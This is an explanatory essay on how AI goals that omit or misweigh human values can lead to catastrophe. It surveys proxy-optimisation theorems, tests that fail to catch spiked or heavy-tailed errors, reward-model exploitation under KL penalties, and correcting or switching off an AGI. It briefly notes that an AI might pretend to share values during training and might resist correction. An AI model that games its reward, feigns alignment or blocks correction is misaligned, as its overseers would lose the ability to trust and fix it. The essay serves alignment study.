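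*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the argument, describes a choice between a certain common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Its authors have a strong intuition that they should choose the utopia, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken. Someone could agree that the gamble has higher expected value and still think it wrong to impose it on everyone. But an AGI built only to maximise expected value on a linear scale would take the gamble. A fussy view could therefore be dangerous in an AGI even if it were correct about what makes a future good.

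A narrow target may still be reachable. Almost no arrangement of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers look for the arrangements that can. Moral agreement or trade between people with different values might likewise lead people to a near-best future.

### How many factors are there?

The product model makes great futures rare partly because it has five factors. With other numbers, but the same assumptions, the results are very different:

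| Number of factors | Average value | Share of futures worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.4% |

No ethical principle determines which row to use. The treatment of digital minds could count as one factor or as separate factors for ownership, death and voting rights. Splitting it up makes great futures rarer in this model, even though nothing about the world has changed.

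The factors also probably aren't independent. A society wise enough to treat animals well would probably treat digital minds better too. If all five factors always had the same score, 13% of futures, rather than 1.5%, would be at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile. The model is also optimistic in one way, because it multiplies only positive numbers and so leaves out futures worse than extinction. It shows how much damage one bad factor can do if values multiply, but it can't be used to estimate how common great futures are.

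### A better argument for a ceiling

MacAskill has since developed a bounded view that is harder to dismiss. His draft *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) starts from the idea that a universe of varied, excellent lives is better than one with the same number of copies of the single best life. The view can be pictured as a colour wheel on which each point is a possible kind of experience. Each good experience lights up its own point and the area around it, but adds less light the more similar experiences there already are. The value of the world is the total light from good experiences minus the total from bad ones. In a simplified version with nine areas, any number of copies of one life is worth less than 6, but a varied population can get close to 9.

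This gives a reason for the ceiling besides avoiding absurd gambles, which is that there are only so many kinds of good experience. It also seems to solve the problem of the one miserable star system. Bad experiences still count separately, but one star system of them would light only a tiny part of the wheel, so it would take away very little.

The view is still demanding. Getting close to the maximum possible value would probably take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people would include only a small fraction of them. An AGI that filled the universe with identical blissful minds would also lose almost all possible value, though total utilitarians might consider that outcome perfect.

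According to Forethought, the view's greatest weakness is how it treats very bad worlds, because under it, once enough suffering of one kind exists, more of the same hardly counts. In his responses to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill also accepts that the view probably won't persuade people who think a universe of identical blissful lives would be best.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the whole approach. It argues that people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, which John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living", so no theorist can calculate the best future in advance. But it also accepts that some futures are much better than others, so it too needs a way to compare them. Its objection works better against precise fractions of the best feasible future than against the claim that losing consciousness, say, would be a disaster.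 MacAskill thinks we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like. If he is right, an AGI that optimised for anyone's current list of values would almost certainly be using an incomplete list.

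## What happens to values that an AGI's goal leaves out?

An AGI whose goal omits some values might leave them roughly as they were, or sacrifice them to get more of what the goal includes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model to find out which would happen. They compare the problem to that of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his wish made no exception for food.

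### A world on a budget

The model describes the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, such as how happy they are or how many species survive. It has four parts:

- *True value*, written U(s) for a state s, depends on every feature, and more of any feature is better.
- *A resource constraint* limits what anyone can achieve. Every feature costs something, and a state is affordable only if its total cost fits the budget, written C(s) ≤ 0.
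- *A floor* for each feature is the lowest level it can reach. The number of species can't fall below zero.
- *The proxy*, which the machine maximises, rises with some of the features and doesn't depend on the others at all.

When an AGI's goal leaves out some of the features people value, the AGI moves the world through states its resources allow until that goal's proxy is as high as possible. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls this kind of goal a subset proxy. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show that a goal that includes every feature but weighs them wrongly can also be disastrous.

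Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a company that recommends content to its users and cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard, so the company tells its system to maximise only revenue and engagement. In their simulation, true value is the sum of the four features, and the squares of the features can't add up to more than 100. True value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, whichever two features the company told the system to maximise.

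### Why omitted values fall to the floor

The proof is short. Suppose the machine has finished and some omitted feature is still above its floor.

1. Lower that feature slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on that feature.
2. This frees some resources, because every feature costs something.
3. Spend those resources on a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy rises.
4. The machine therefore hadn't finished, which contradicts the starting assumption.

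Once the machine has raised the proxy as high as it can, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum. The machine doesn't need to dislike these features to sacrifice them. If the proxy is revenue, the machine would wipe out a thousand species to earn one more cent, because its goal gives them no weight.

The proof doesn't yet show that the final state is bad, since people might not lose much if an unimportant feature fell to its floor. But it gives a reason to expect an omitted value to score zero rather than just low, which makes the question of how values combine more pressing. If no feature in the company's example can fall below zero, the best mix is 5 of each, which adds up to 20. The machine ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, which adds up to 14.1, or 71% of the best. If the four values were multiplied instead of added, the machine's total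 would be zero.

### Happiness without beauty

Neth uses a simpler example with only two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each extra unit of a feature therefore uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each and is worth 6.64.

Beauty is hard to measure, so people tell the machine to maximise happiness. Suppose the world starts with 3 units of happiness and 3 of beauty, and the machine gives up beauty only when it has to.

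| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The machine first uses idle resources to increase happiness, and the world improves. Then it gives up more and more beauty for each added unit of happiness. The last quarter unit of happiness removes two units of beauty, and the world ends up worse than it began.

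If the world had started with 2 of each, worth 4, the same machine would have reached the same final state and left people slightly better off. Neth therefore measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the final state, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the starting state minus the value of the final state. It is 1.75 for the world that started at (3, 3) and −0.25 for the one that started at (2, 2), where the minus sign means a gain.

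Ideal loss also shows how much people should be willing to give up for a better goal. If they would lose less than 2.4 by finding and maximising the true value, they should do that instead of using the proxy.

### How bad can it get?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem says when the damage has no limit. It depends on a condition that Neth calls Compactness:

*For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.*

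A set of points is compact if it includes its edges and doesn't go on forever in any direction. The condition means, roughly, that if you change the world far enough in any direction, it either requires more resources than are available or is worth less than u. The floors are deliberately left out of this condition.

By the theorem, Compactness is equivalent to the following condition. For every subset proxy, every feature it omits and every level of true value, however low, fully optimising the proxy will push true value down to that level or below if the omitted feature's floor is low enough.

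Neth's example satisfies Compactness, so we can see how this works by letting beauty go negative, as ugliness. Happiness can never reach 4.33, however low beauty falls, because 2ˣ can't exceed 20. If the floor for beauty is −1, the machine ends in a state worth about 3.3, and even the world that started at (2, 2) ends up worse off. If the floor is −100, the final state is worth about −96, and going from zero beauty to −100 has added less than 0.08 to happiness.

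Some trades between values stay beneficial however far they go. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x always makes room for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so true value is highest when the machine drives x to its minimum. Compactness fails here, and the proxy does no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that Compactness does hold if the benefit of each extra unit of a feature shrinks towards zero, the resources it uses do not, and neither depends on the other features. Diminishing returns are common. For example, a tenth concert in one week adds less than the first.

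Neth has two objections to relying on this condition. One is that it is too weak to show that a proxy will do harm, because it describes what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they might not be. In the world that started at (2, 2), people are better off only because beauty can't fall below zero.

Neth's other objection is that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state has a value below −100, then the states worth at least −100 include every feasible state, and without the floors the feasible states go on forever. Compactness therefore fails, but the proxy can be just as harmful. Neth shows this by rescaling x + y to fit between 0 and 1, which keeps the ranking of states the same, so the machine still ends up in the same corner with no beauty.

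### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions that account for the real floors. Let S be the set of states that are within the resource limit and don't fall below the floors, and let s₀ be the present state.

*Minimal Balance: if a state in S has the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its floor there.*

Minimal Balance is the assumption that an ideal world would contain some of at least one feature that the proxy leaves out. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where the proxy represents only some of them. A good settlement would give something to at least one person without a representative. Given Minimal Balance, ideal proxy loss is always positive, because the machine drives every omitted feature to its minimum, while in the best state at least one is above its minimum.

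*Actual Balance: some omitted feature k is above its floor in s₀, and U(s₀) > U(s) for every state s in S where k is at its floor.*

This stronger condition requires that the present world already has some of an omitted feature, and that losing all of it would leave things worse than they are now, whatever people gained in return. Given Actual Balance, actual proxy loss is positive too. The happiness example always satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best state has 3.32 of beauty. It satisfies Actual Balance when the starting point is (3, 3) but not when it is (2, 2), because a world with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty is better than the starting world, which is worth 4.

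Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. It could reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more. But if the papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make up for it, and the department would have done better to change nothing.

Both conditions also require less precision about value than Compactness does. Actual Balance assumes only that some states are better than others. It doesn't depend on how much better they are, so it avoids disputes over what fraction of the best feasible future a given world achieves.

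### Does the real world satisfy Actual Balance?

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already fairly well-rounded and there is often some reason for the way things are. That seems right for a department with a fixed budget, but it is less clear for an AGI, which could make the budget much larger.

Suppose new technology raises the limit in Neth's example from 20 to 200. The machine that maximises happiness now ends with 7.64 of happiness and no beauty, which is better than the starting point of 3 of each, worth 6. Actual Balance no longer holds. But ideal proxy loss has more than doubled, from 2.4 to about 5.7, because people could have had 6.64 of each. So a goal that omits something can leave people better off than they are today, but with much less than they could have had.

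But that depends on adding the two features. If true value were x times y, the starting point would be worth 9 and the machine's final state 0, whatever the budget. When a feature multiplies the rest of the value like this, Actual Balance holds whenever the present world has positive value.

Whether Actual Balance holds in the real world therefore depends on which value is missing. It probably doesn't hold for music, since a world without music could still be much better than ours if it had no disease, poverty or war. Yudkowsky would probably say it holds for novelty, while a hedonist would probably disagree.

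Consciousness is the best candidate for a value whose loss alone would be catastrophic, because on many views a world without it has no value at all. But losing it would make the world worse only if the present world is better than nothing. Someone who thinks the suffering of farm animals outweighs everything good about today's world would have to rank a lifeless planet above it.

Actual Balance applies if even one omitted feature meets its condition. A goal that left out hundreds of things would probably leave out at least one that people couldn't do without. But if the goal included consciousness, freedom from suffering and a few other essentials, the case for expecting a world worse than today's would be much weaker.

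*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is more pessimistic about growth. In its model, a sufficiently capable machine that maximises a proxy produces worse outcomes than today's unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A machine with limited capabilities can improve on today's outcomes even with a crude proxy, if it is the right one. This suggests that greater capability wouldn't make up for a goal that leaves out much of what people want, though this result, like the others, comes from a model.

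### What the model leaves out

*Values that rise together.* The proof assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources, but often it doesn't. A factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to keep her workers healthy, because sick workers produce less. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) accept that unmeasured qualities can "free-ride" on measured ones in this way, but argue that this only reduces the neglect unless the two are perfectly correlated.

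The connection can also break. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a proxy can track what people value in the cases they have seen and still mislead a machine that maximises it, though not every proxy does. The factory owner's reason to care about workers' health disappears when robots can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same for whole economies. An AGI that never depended on people would have even less reason to protect them as a side effect of pursuing its goal.

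*Partly good goals.* Wang and Huang build on a result from economics by Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks neglect those that are hard to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, the machine's goal combines its score with what people really want. Suppose two tasks matter equally, only one counts towards the score, and results grow with the square root of effort. If the score has a weight of 80% and the true goal 20%, the machine spends about 4% of its effort on the unmeasured task. That small share raises the overall result to 83% of the best possible, compared with 71% for a machine that pursues only its score.

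Wang and Huang also expect people to measure a shrinking share of what matters as machines get more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950, so testing every pair soon becomes impractical. But this is only a count of the unmeasured qualities, and most of them might matter very little.

The theorem describes only the end of the process, not how long it takes to get there. In the example that started at (3, 3), the machine could achieve 80% of the possible gain in happiness before the world became worse than it was at the start. How soon a real AGI would pass that point depends on its abilities and the world's spare capacity.

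*Uncertainty.* Neth suggests that the results still hold if we treat each feature as an average over everything that might happen. But averages don't show whether good things occur together. Suppose one coin toss decides between a happy, ugly world and a beautiful, miserable one, and another decides between a world that is both happy and beautiful and one that is neither. Average happiness and beauty are the same in both gambles, but someone who thinks each is worth little without the other would much prefer the second. The model also leaves out machines that are unsure what people want, and such machines might avoid irreversible trades.

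In the model, one machine is the only thing that changes the world. If several AGIs shared power, one might protect what another's goal left out, as a music charity can save lessons that a school would cut. A value that none of them included would have no such protection. Wang and Huang leave the case of several AGIs to future work. Neth notes that natural disasters or hostile agents could also lower true value or interfere with the machine.

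*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies the goal its developers specified. A real AGI might therefore never reach the extreme state in the proof, or it might head for a different extreme because it learned a slightly different goal. Rohin Shah, who publishes the Alignment Newsletter, called the model a good formalisation of several important ideas. But he dislikes the assumption that AI risk comes from machines that maximise the wrong function, and says he is probably in the minority. If he is right, the theorem is a warning about one way of building an AGI more than about AGI in general.

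### Changing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider cases where people can change the proxy at regular intervals or switch the machine off.

To choose a new proxy, people need to know each feature's *sensitivity*, (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is the extra true value from a small increase in feature i divided by the extra resources that increase uses. When the happiness machine has reached (4, 2), a little more beauty uses a quarter of the resources that the same amount of happiness would, so beauty is four times as sensitive. People should now tell the machine to maximise beauty. It will trade happiness for beauty, and true value will rise until there is 3.32 of each.

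Then they have to step in again. If they are late, the machine will carry on to a world with beauty at 4.25 and happiness at zero, which is just as bad as the one they were trying to avoid. The method therefore works only if the machine can't change the world much between checks. A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter found it interesting that frequent updates matter even when every change is reversible.

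The machine also mustn't be wasteful. A wasteful one might destroy a huge amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness before anyone could react, so the only safe order would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which lowers omitted features only when that frees resources to raise the proxy. Another approach is to make the machine hold every omitted feature constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. If people combine the two approaches and always build the proxy from the most and least sensitive features, the world ends up in the best state that its resources allow.

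Neth objects that people use a proxy because they can't measure everything they care about, yet these methods require them to measure it. They have to know how sensitive every feature is, which means knowing how true value changes. The machine can also hold a feature constant only if it can tell when that feature is changing. If people could do all that, it isn't clear why they would need a proxy. Stopping when things get worse requires less information, but people would still have to notice the decline in time.

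The objection is a little too strong, because people can often tell that something is missing without being able to measure it. If a city tells its planners to speed up traffic, residents will soon complain about the noise, and the council can then tell the planners to limit noise too, without needing a formula for a good city. Neth himself accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent it from failing.

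That works when the people who lose out notice and can complain. Farm animals can't, and neither can people who haven't been born. If an AGI replaced all conscious beings with unconscious machines, nobody would be left to complain.

The method also requires the machine to let people change its goal, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. If nobody could correct the AGI, it would have to find the values its goal left out and want to add them. Its original goal would then need to give it a reason to look for missing values.

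## How much damage can a small error in the goal do?

An AGI's goal could include everything people value and still be slightly wrong about some of it. In 2019 the researcher Katja Grace questioned the common view that almost any such error would leave the future worthless. She noted that the usual examples involve someone listing what people care about and forgetting an item such as boredom or consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine that has learned from many pictures of faces doesn't make that sort of mistake. Its model of a face differs a little from ours, but it draws convincing faces. A machine that learned values from examples might get them similarly close to right.

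Grace later published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a longer list of gaps in the case for existential risk from AI. According to *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a summary of that list, she still thought small differences between utility functions might not be catastrophic.

But drawing a convincing face is easier than what a powerful optimiser does. One reader of Grace's 2019 argument asked what happens if you search for the picture that a classifier scores as most cat-like. Such searches on neural networks tend to produce noise and meaningless patterns that the network responds to strongly. An AGI that pushed the world towards the highest score on its learned values would be running the same kind of search over futures instead of pictures. Another reader pointed out that an AI might only pretend to share people's values during training, and then nothing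 would keep its real goal close to theirs.

### What counts as a small error?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, replied that whether value is fragile depends on what is doing the optimising. He measures fragility by how much worse the future gets when the goals of whoever is steering it change by a given amount. The same flawed description of human values could be disastrous in a machine that maximises it but fairly harmless in one that optimises mildly. He thinks people often talk past each other because one side imagines a single all-powerful maximiser and the other imagines many roughly decent systems that keep each other in check. Grace had made the related point that an AI with slightly wrong values matters less if people can correct it faster than its influence grows.

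John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people can discuss fragility without settling all of that, but only if they say which changes count as small. Two goals that look nearly identical to us might be very different in the terms an AI uses to represent the world, and the reverse can happen too. In an economy of AI-run companies, for example, two outcomes might count as similar if they were equally profitable, so a town with a library and a town without one could count as almost the same.

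*Formalizing the fragility of values*, an outline of a research project, gives the most extreme case. Putting a minus sign in front of a description of human values changes it by about one bit, but a machine that optimised the result would create the worst world it could. According to the same outline, though, small changes usually have small effects.

### Flat peaks and steep ones

Wentworth sketched a simple way to see when they do. Picture value as a hill with the best possible world at the top. Near the top of a smooth hill, the loss from stopping in slightly the wrong place is roughly

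loss = ½ × curvature × (distance from the top)²

where the curvature says how sharply the hill bends. Suppose an error in its goal makes a machine stop 0.1 away from the best point. If the curvature is 0.01, the loss is 0.00005, which nobody would notice. If the curvature is 100, the loss is 0.5. To lose that much on the flat hill, the machine would have to stop 10 units away, a hundred times as far.

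Real values have many dimensions, and an error of the same size does more harm in some than in others. People could live with a wide range of house colours but only a narrow range of oxygen levels. The damage therefore depends on whether the machine's errors are in the sensitive dimensions, and on whether it can change those dimensions at all.

Wentworth warned that his sketch has many problems. One is that it describes only the area around one peak. A machine with a slightly wrong goal might not stay there, because its goal might rank some distant and terrible world higher. To rule that out, we need to know something about the errors in the machine's goal everywhere, not just near the peak.

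### An error that is small everywhere

If the machine never misjudges any available policy by much, it can't do much harm. A policy here is a complete plan for what to do in every situation. Let V be a policy's true value and U the value the machine assigns to it, and suppose the two never differ by more than e. Call the truly best policy *b* and the machine's choice *m*. Then:

1. V(m) ≥ U(m) − e, because the machine overrates its own choice by at most e.
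2. U(m) ≥ U(b), because the machine chose *m*.
3. U(b) ≥ V(b) − e, because it underrates the best policy by at most e.

Together these give V(m) ≥ V(b) − 2e, so people lose at most 2e. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and the machine is never wrong by more than 2 points, its choice is within 4 points of the best. The loss can come close to 4 points. For example, the machine might score a policy worth 80 at 78 and one worth 76.1 at 78.1, then choose the second and lose 3.9 points.

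Turner cites a version for rewards collected over time, in which the loss is at most 2e per step. Over a long future, the total loss can grow very large but stays the same small share of what was available.

The guarantee holds however hard the machine optimises, so a superintelligence with a uniformly small error would be as safe, in this sense, as a weak machine with the same error. But greater ability usually brings new options, and the error has to be small for those too, including options no person has thought of.

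### An error that is small on average

People can't check every option, so in practice they would test a sample and measure how often the machine's judgments match theirs, which doesn't give the same protection as checking them all.

Suppose an AGI chooses among a million possible futures, each worth between 0 and 1. It scores them all correctly except the worst, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 1. If every other future scores below 1, the AGI will choose the worst one, even though its average error is only one millionth. Testing it on 10,000 futures chosen at random would have a 99% chance of missing the error.

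Cross and colleagues turn this worry into a series of theorems. They describe an optimiser as something that changes the probabilities of different states of the world to suit a target. With no power, it changes nothing. More power never lowers the expected score on the target, and as power grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states that score close to the maximum.

A machine's value function is *catastrophic*, in their sense, if optimising it in this way drives expected human value down to the lowest level any state has. It must do so for every optimiser of this kind and for all starting probabilities, so a goal that ruined the world under some optimisers but improved it under others wouldn't count. They also define partial catastrophes, in which human value ends up at or below a chosen level η (eta).

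### The railway junction

Their first theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states. In their example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction with two trains approaching.

| What the trains do | Human value | Machine's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The machine is right about three states out of four, but a strong optimiser with these values will crash the trains. The theorem extends this to any number of states. If people consider no state perfect, a single error can make the goal catastrophic. Such a goal can always be built by copying the human values exactly, except that the worst state gets the top score. With twenty switches there are over a million states, and a test would have to guarantee that the machine is right about every one of them.

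If people consider some states perfect, it takes more errors to make the goal catastrophic (assuming people assign at least three different values). The scale stops at 1, so even if the machine gives the worst state the top score, that state only ties with any perfect state the machine rates correctly. Disaster is certain only if the machine also underrates every perfect state. In this model, people are therefore safer if they consider many different states perfect.

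The theorem is about unlimited power, but a flawed goal can look excellent at much lower levels of power. One kind of optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × score), where k is the machine's power, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a crash starts out as a one-in-a-million event and the other three outcomes are equally likely.

| Power (k) | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
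|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 150 | 91% | 0.08 |

At a power of 50, the railway runs almost perfectly and crashes are still very rare. Someone who judged the machine by its results would probably give it more power. Cross and colleagues fear that people could likewise watch a superintelligence carefully and see no warning of trouble.

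### A thin spike

The second theorem covers worlds that vary continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test now allows small disagreements, so a machine passes if, on a randomly drawn state, the chance that it disagrees with people by more than α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that however small α and β are, and whatever people value, some machine with a catastrophic goal passes.

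The proof again starts from a copy of human values and changes it in two main ways:

- It trims the highest values slightly, by less than α, so that no ordinary state gets the top score.
- It adds a narrow spike at the worst state, rising to the top score of 1.

The test is less likely to land on a narrower spike, and the spike can be as narrow as necessary. (A second spike, pointing down, keeps the machine's values on the full scale from 0 to 1.) A strong enough optimiser then moves the world to the tip of the upward spike, where human value is zero.

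The spike doesn't have to be very narrow. In a world with ten dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.1 fills less than three ten-billionths of the space. Describing the real world would take vastly more than ten dimensions.

Testing the worst state directly helps only a little. If people always check it, the machine's values have to be right there, which rules out a total catastrophe. But the spike in those values can still be at a neighboring state that is almost as bad.

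People could rule out spikes, meaning large errors confined to a small range of states, if they could show that neither their own values nor the machine's ever change sharply between similar states. A large error in one state would then come with errors in similar states, so a dense enough set of tests would find it. But testing only ten positions along each of a hundred dimensions would take 10¹⁰⁰ tests. Understanding how the machine represents values would probably be more practical than continuing to sample its judgements.

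### The right values in the wrong proportions

In the third model, the machine cares about everything people care about, and both always prefer more of any value. They disagree only about how much of one value is worth giving up for another. This mistake differs from omitting a value.

Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. It cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Cheaper ingredients mean more meals and less satisfaction. The *frontier* is the set of outcomes where the restaurant can't improve one without giving up some of the other. The AI will always end up somewhere on the frontier, because anywhere else it could improve one without making the other worse. But one end of the frontier is a restaurant that serves as many meals as it can and satisfies nobody.

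By the theorem, some goal of this kind takes human value to η or below if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. A machine whose goal includes all the right things therefore can't do worse than the worst point on the frontier. How bad that point is depends on the shape of the frontier. It usually won't be the worst possible world, because other worlds will be worse in every respect. Cross and colleagues call the shapes that allow a total catastrophe "not terribly natural", and say the same of shapes that rule out even a partial one.

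The theorem also puts no limit on how wrong the proportions are, so it doesn't show that a *slightly* wrong weighting is dangerous. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, where the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, suppose people weigh the two equally but the machine gives beauty less weight than happiness.

| Machine's weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | Share of best value if people add the two | Share if they multiply them |
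|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 97% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 76% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 64% | 0% |

Halving beauty's weight does little harm, even if the values are multiplied together. But a weight of 0.05 is as bad as leaving beauty out, because even the first unit of beauty then adds less to the AGI's goal than the same resources would add elsewhere, so the AGI produces none. In this example, the weights need to be only roughly right, but a token weight isn't enough.

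### Would training find such a goal?

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic goals exist. They don't show that training is likely to produce one. They call the spiked function in their proof "not particularly natural" and expect that the most natural goals for a machine that passed a demanding test would be well aligned with people. This is compatible with Grace's view. A learned idea of a face could in principle have a bizarre flaw at one particular arrangement of pixels, but training might rarely produce such a flaw.

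Estimating how likely catastrophe is requires estimating how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that simpler goals are more likely, since there is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But how simple a function is depends on the programming language used to describe it, so the estimate could be almost anything without a further assumption about training. A simple goal also isn't necessarily safe. Reversed human values are nearly as simple as human values, though an AI with them would fail almost any test immediately.

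*Formalizing the fragility of values* offers the guess that a non-trivial fraction of the approximate values that could end up in an AI would lead to catastrophe under plausible optimisation, and that another non-trivial fraction would lead to a good outcome. Nobody has measured either fraction.

The theorems do give a reason to prefer machines that don't always choose the option they score highest. Cross and colleagues mention *quantilizers*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from, for example, the 1% of its options that it scores highest. In the example with a million futures, a maximiser always chooses the worst one, whereas this quantilizer has only a one in 10,000 chance of doing so. The drawback is that it will also usually miss the best future.

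### When the highest scores come from the largest errors

Other researchers treat errors as random and ask what we can infer from a very high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the machine's score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is the error. The answer depends largely on how common extreme errors are.

An error is *light-tailed* if extreme values become rare very quickly, as with people's heights (nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult). It is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with returns on financial investments (one investment can do ten times as well as the average).

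Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. A plan that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3, and one that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. On average, half the score is error, but harder optimisation still leads to better plans. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected true value grows without limit as the required score rises, provided that errors are independent of true value, their tails are light enough, and true value has no upper limit.

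Suppose the machine scores most plans accurately but overrates one in a million, by anything from ten points to ten thousand. If it searches through a billion plans, about a thousand of them will be overrated, and the top-scoring plan will almost certainly be one of the most overrated. Its true value will be about the same as that of a plan picked at random. Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens in the limit when errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails than value does. They call it "catastrophic Goodhart", but it is much milder than a catastrophe in Cross and colleagues' sense, because it leaves people no better or worse off than a random choice would.

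The result also applies to a machine that picks at random among all plans that score above a threshold. Settling for "good enough" therefore doesn't help if the threshold is so high that most plans that pass it are overrated.

### Does staying close to familiar behaviour help?

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score well on it. To stop the chatbot from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they usually add a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of its answers have moved from their original values.

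Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail if errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a chatbot behaves as before, except that one answer in a thousand is so badly misjudged that it scores 1,000. That raises its average score by about 1. One answer in a million that scores a million would raise the average by the same amount and leave the chatbot's behaviour almost unchanged. With heavy-tailed errors, the chatbot can reach any average score this way while the penalty shrinks towards zero and its answers become no more useful. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the argument, adds that if true value is heavy-tailed too, there is no guarantee about what happens to it.

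This shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think real training would more likely raise the score and the penalty together, which might still produce good results.

They also looked for heavy tails in two fairly small reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each, and used one to score 16,000 texts from a chatbot. Most of the scores looked roughly like a bell curve, which suggests light tails, though one test was ambiguous. When they searched for strings that got unusually high scores from one of the models, the ones they found were so unlike the chatbot's normal output that using them 1% of the time would have incurred a large penalty but raised its average score by less than 0.03.

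That is mildly reassuring about those two models, but it is weak evidence about an AGI, whose options would be far stranger than text strings. Kwa and colleagues also note that heavy tails are common in the real world.

### When errors and bad outcomes go together

Light tails are reassuring only if a plan's error is unrelated to its true value. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on value. They suggest this explains why researchers have measured over-optimisation in reward models even though the tails look light.

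Errors can do damage even when they average zero. In one of their examples, the machine judges very good and very bad plans perfectly, but judges ordinary plans with large random errors that average zero. As the machine demands higher scores, the expected value of its choice falls back to that of an ordinary plan. Excellent plans are so rare that nearly all the very high scores go to ordinary plans that were overrated by chance.

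Optimising an imperfect measure of a goal can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case the weak Goodhart's law and the harmful case the strong one. They prove that which case occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how likely very large errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* likewise describes results getting steadily worse as the error becomes heavier-tailed relative to the true value, until further optimisation lowers the true value.

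In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that errors are independent of value. In their main example, the largest errors tend to belong to the worst options, as when the investment that promises the highest return is a fraud. Across all options, the average value is 1 and the minimum is 0. With one set of parameters, options that score above 10 are worth about 0.01 on average, and those that score above 100 are worth about 0.0001. Surprisingly, lighter tails make value fall faster in this example, because they tie large errors more closely to low value.

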